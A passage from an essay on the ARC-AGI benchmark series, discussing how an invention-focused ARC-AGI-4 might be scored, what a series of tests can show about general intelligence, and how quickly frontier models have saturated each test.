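Invention is harder to score than an ARC grid, which has a correct answer, or an ARC-AGI-3 game, which has a winning position. If the designers of an invention task write down the answer beforehand, somebody has already had the idea. Otherwise, people have to judge whether a model's idea is new and good, and judges disagree. The designers could instead set a measurable target with no known best solution, such as packing a set of shapes into the smallest possible box. But AI already handles this kind of problem well, because the goal is given and a computer can check every attempt.

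The choice of tasks will also decide whether the standard for AGI really changes this time. People needed no special talent for the first three tests, and under Chollet's 2024 criterion, AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Ordinary people invent things in small ways, such as making up a game for a bored child or bending a coat hanger to reach keys behind a radiator. If ARC-AGI-4 contains tasks like these and members of the public can do them at the first attempt, a model that fails will lack an ability that most people have, and the argument from the gap between people and AI will work as it did in March.

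If the tasks instead need ideas that only a gifted specialist would have, most people will fail too. A low score would then be no reason to deny that a model has the general intelligence of an ordinary person, and the critics would be right that the goalposts had moved. Recursive self-improvement is an even clearer case, because hardly anyone can improve a frontier model. A test of it could be very useful for judging how fast AI will advance, but it would be little help in finding a gap between AI and ordinary people.

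### What a series of tests can show

No finite test can prove that a machine is able to learn *any* human skill, but nobody has proved that about a person either. We call people generally intelligent after seeing them learn a modest number of different things. A series of tests can give similar evidence about a machine, and we can quantify some of it.

Astra's best score implies that it finished all 55 semi-private games, because it lost at most about 0.1 points, and missing only the last level of a ten-level game would have lowered its score by 0.33. If the 55 games are a fair sample of the games the foundation's designers would make under the same rules, standard statistics give 95% confidence that Astra would finish at least 94.7% of further games of this kind. That is a strong conclusion about small turn-based games, but testing Astra on more of them would provide almost no evidence about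 anything else.

Tests of different abilities add much more. In the invented example, one high score raised the probability of AGI to 26%. If the results on different tests are independent, passing a second raises it to 53%, and passing a third to 78%. Three tests that can all be passed with the same trick, or that all have answers a computer can check, are not independent and provide little more evidence than one. ARC-AGI-4 would add useful evidence if invention turned out to be a separate ability from playing the games.

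Chollet's 2024 criterion uses the series in another way. It asks how hard it has become to find a new gap. One rough sign is how long each test has lasted before a frontier model scored above 90%:

| Test | Release | First frontier model above 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | by the end of 2025 | about six years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | July 2026 | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the companies' memory features | March 2026 | September 2026 | just over five months |
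| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | none by early December | over eight months so far |

By November, ARC Prize's results table showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Models are saturating the tests faster partly because large companies, which ignored the first one for years, now give them more attention and publish their ARC scores. Still, models saturated ARC-AGI-3 in less time than the foundation took to expand it from a three-game preview to the full set. According to Push to Talk, that took about eight months, and the foundation hired eleven game developers to build the test.

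It may gradually become impossible to build a test that is easy for people and hard for AI. Each new test might last for less time than the one before, until a model can pass each one by the time its designers have finished checking it on people. The foundation could track this by recording how many candidate tasks its designers try before they find one that ordinary people can do and the best model cannot. A rise in that number from ten to ten thousand over a few years would be better evidence about the remaining gap than any single score, especially if outsiders were searching too.
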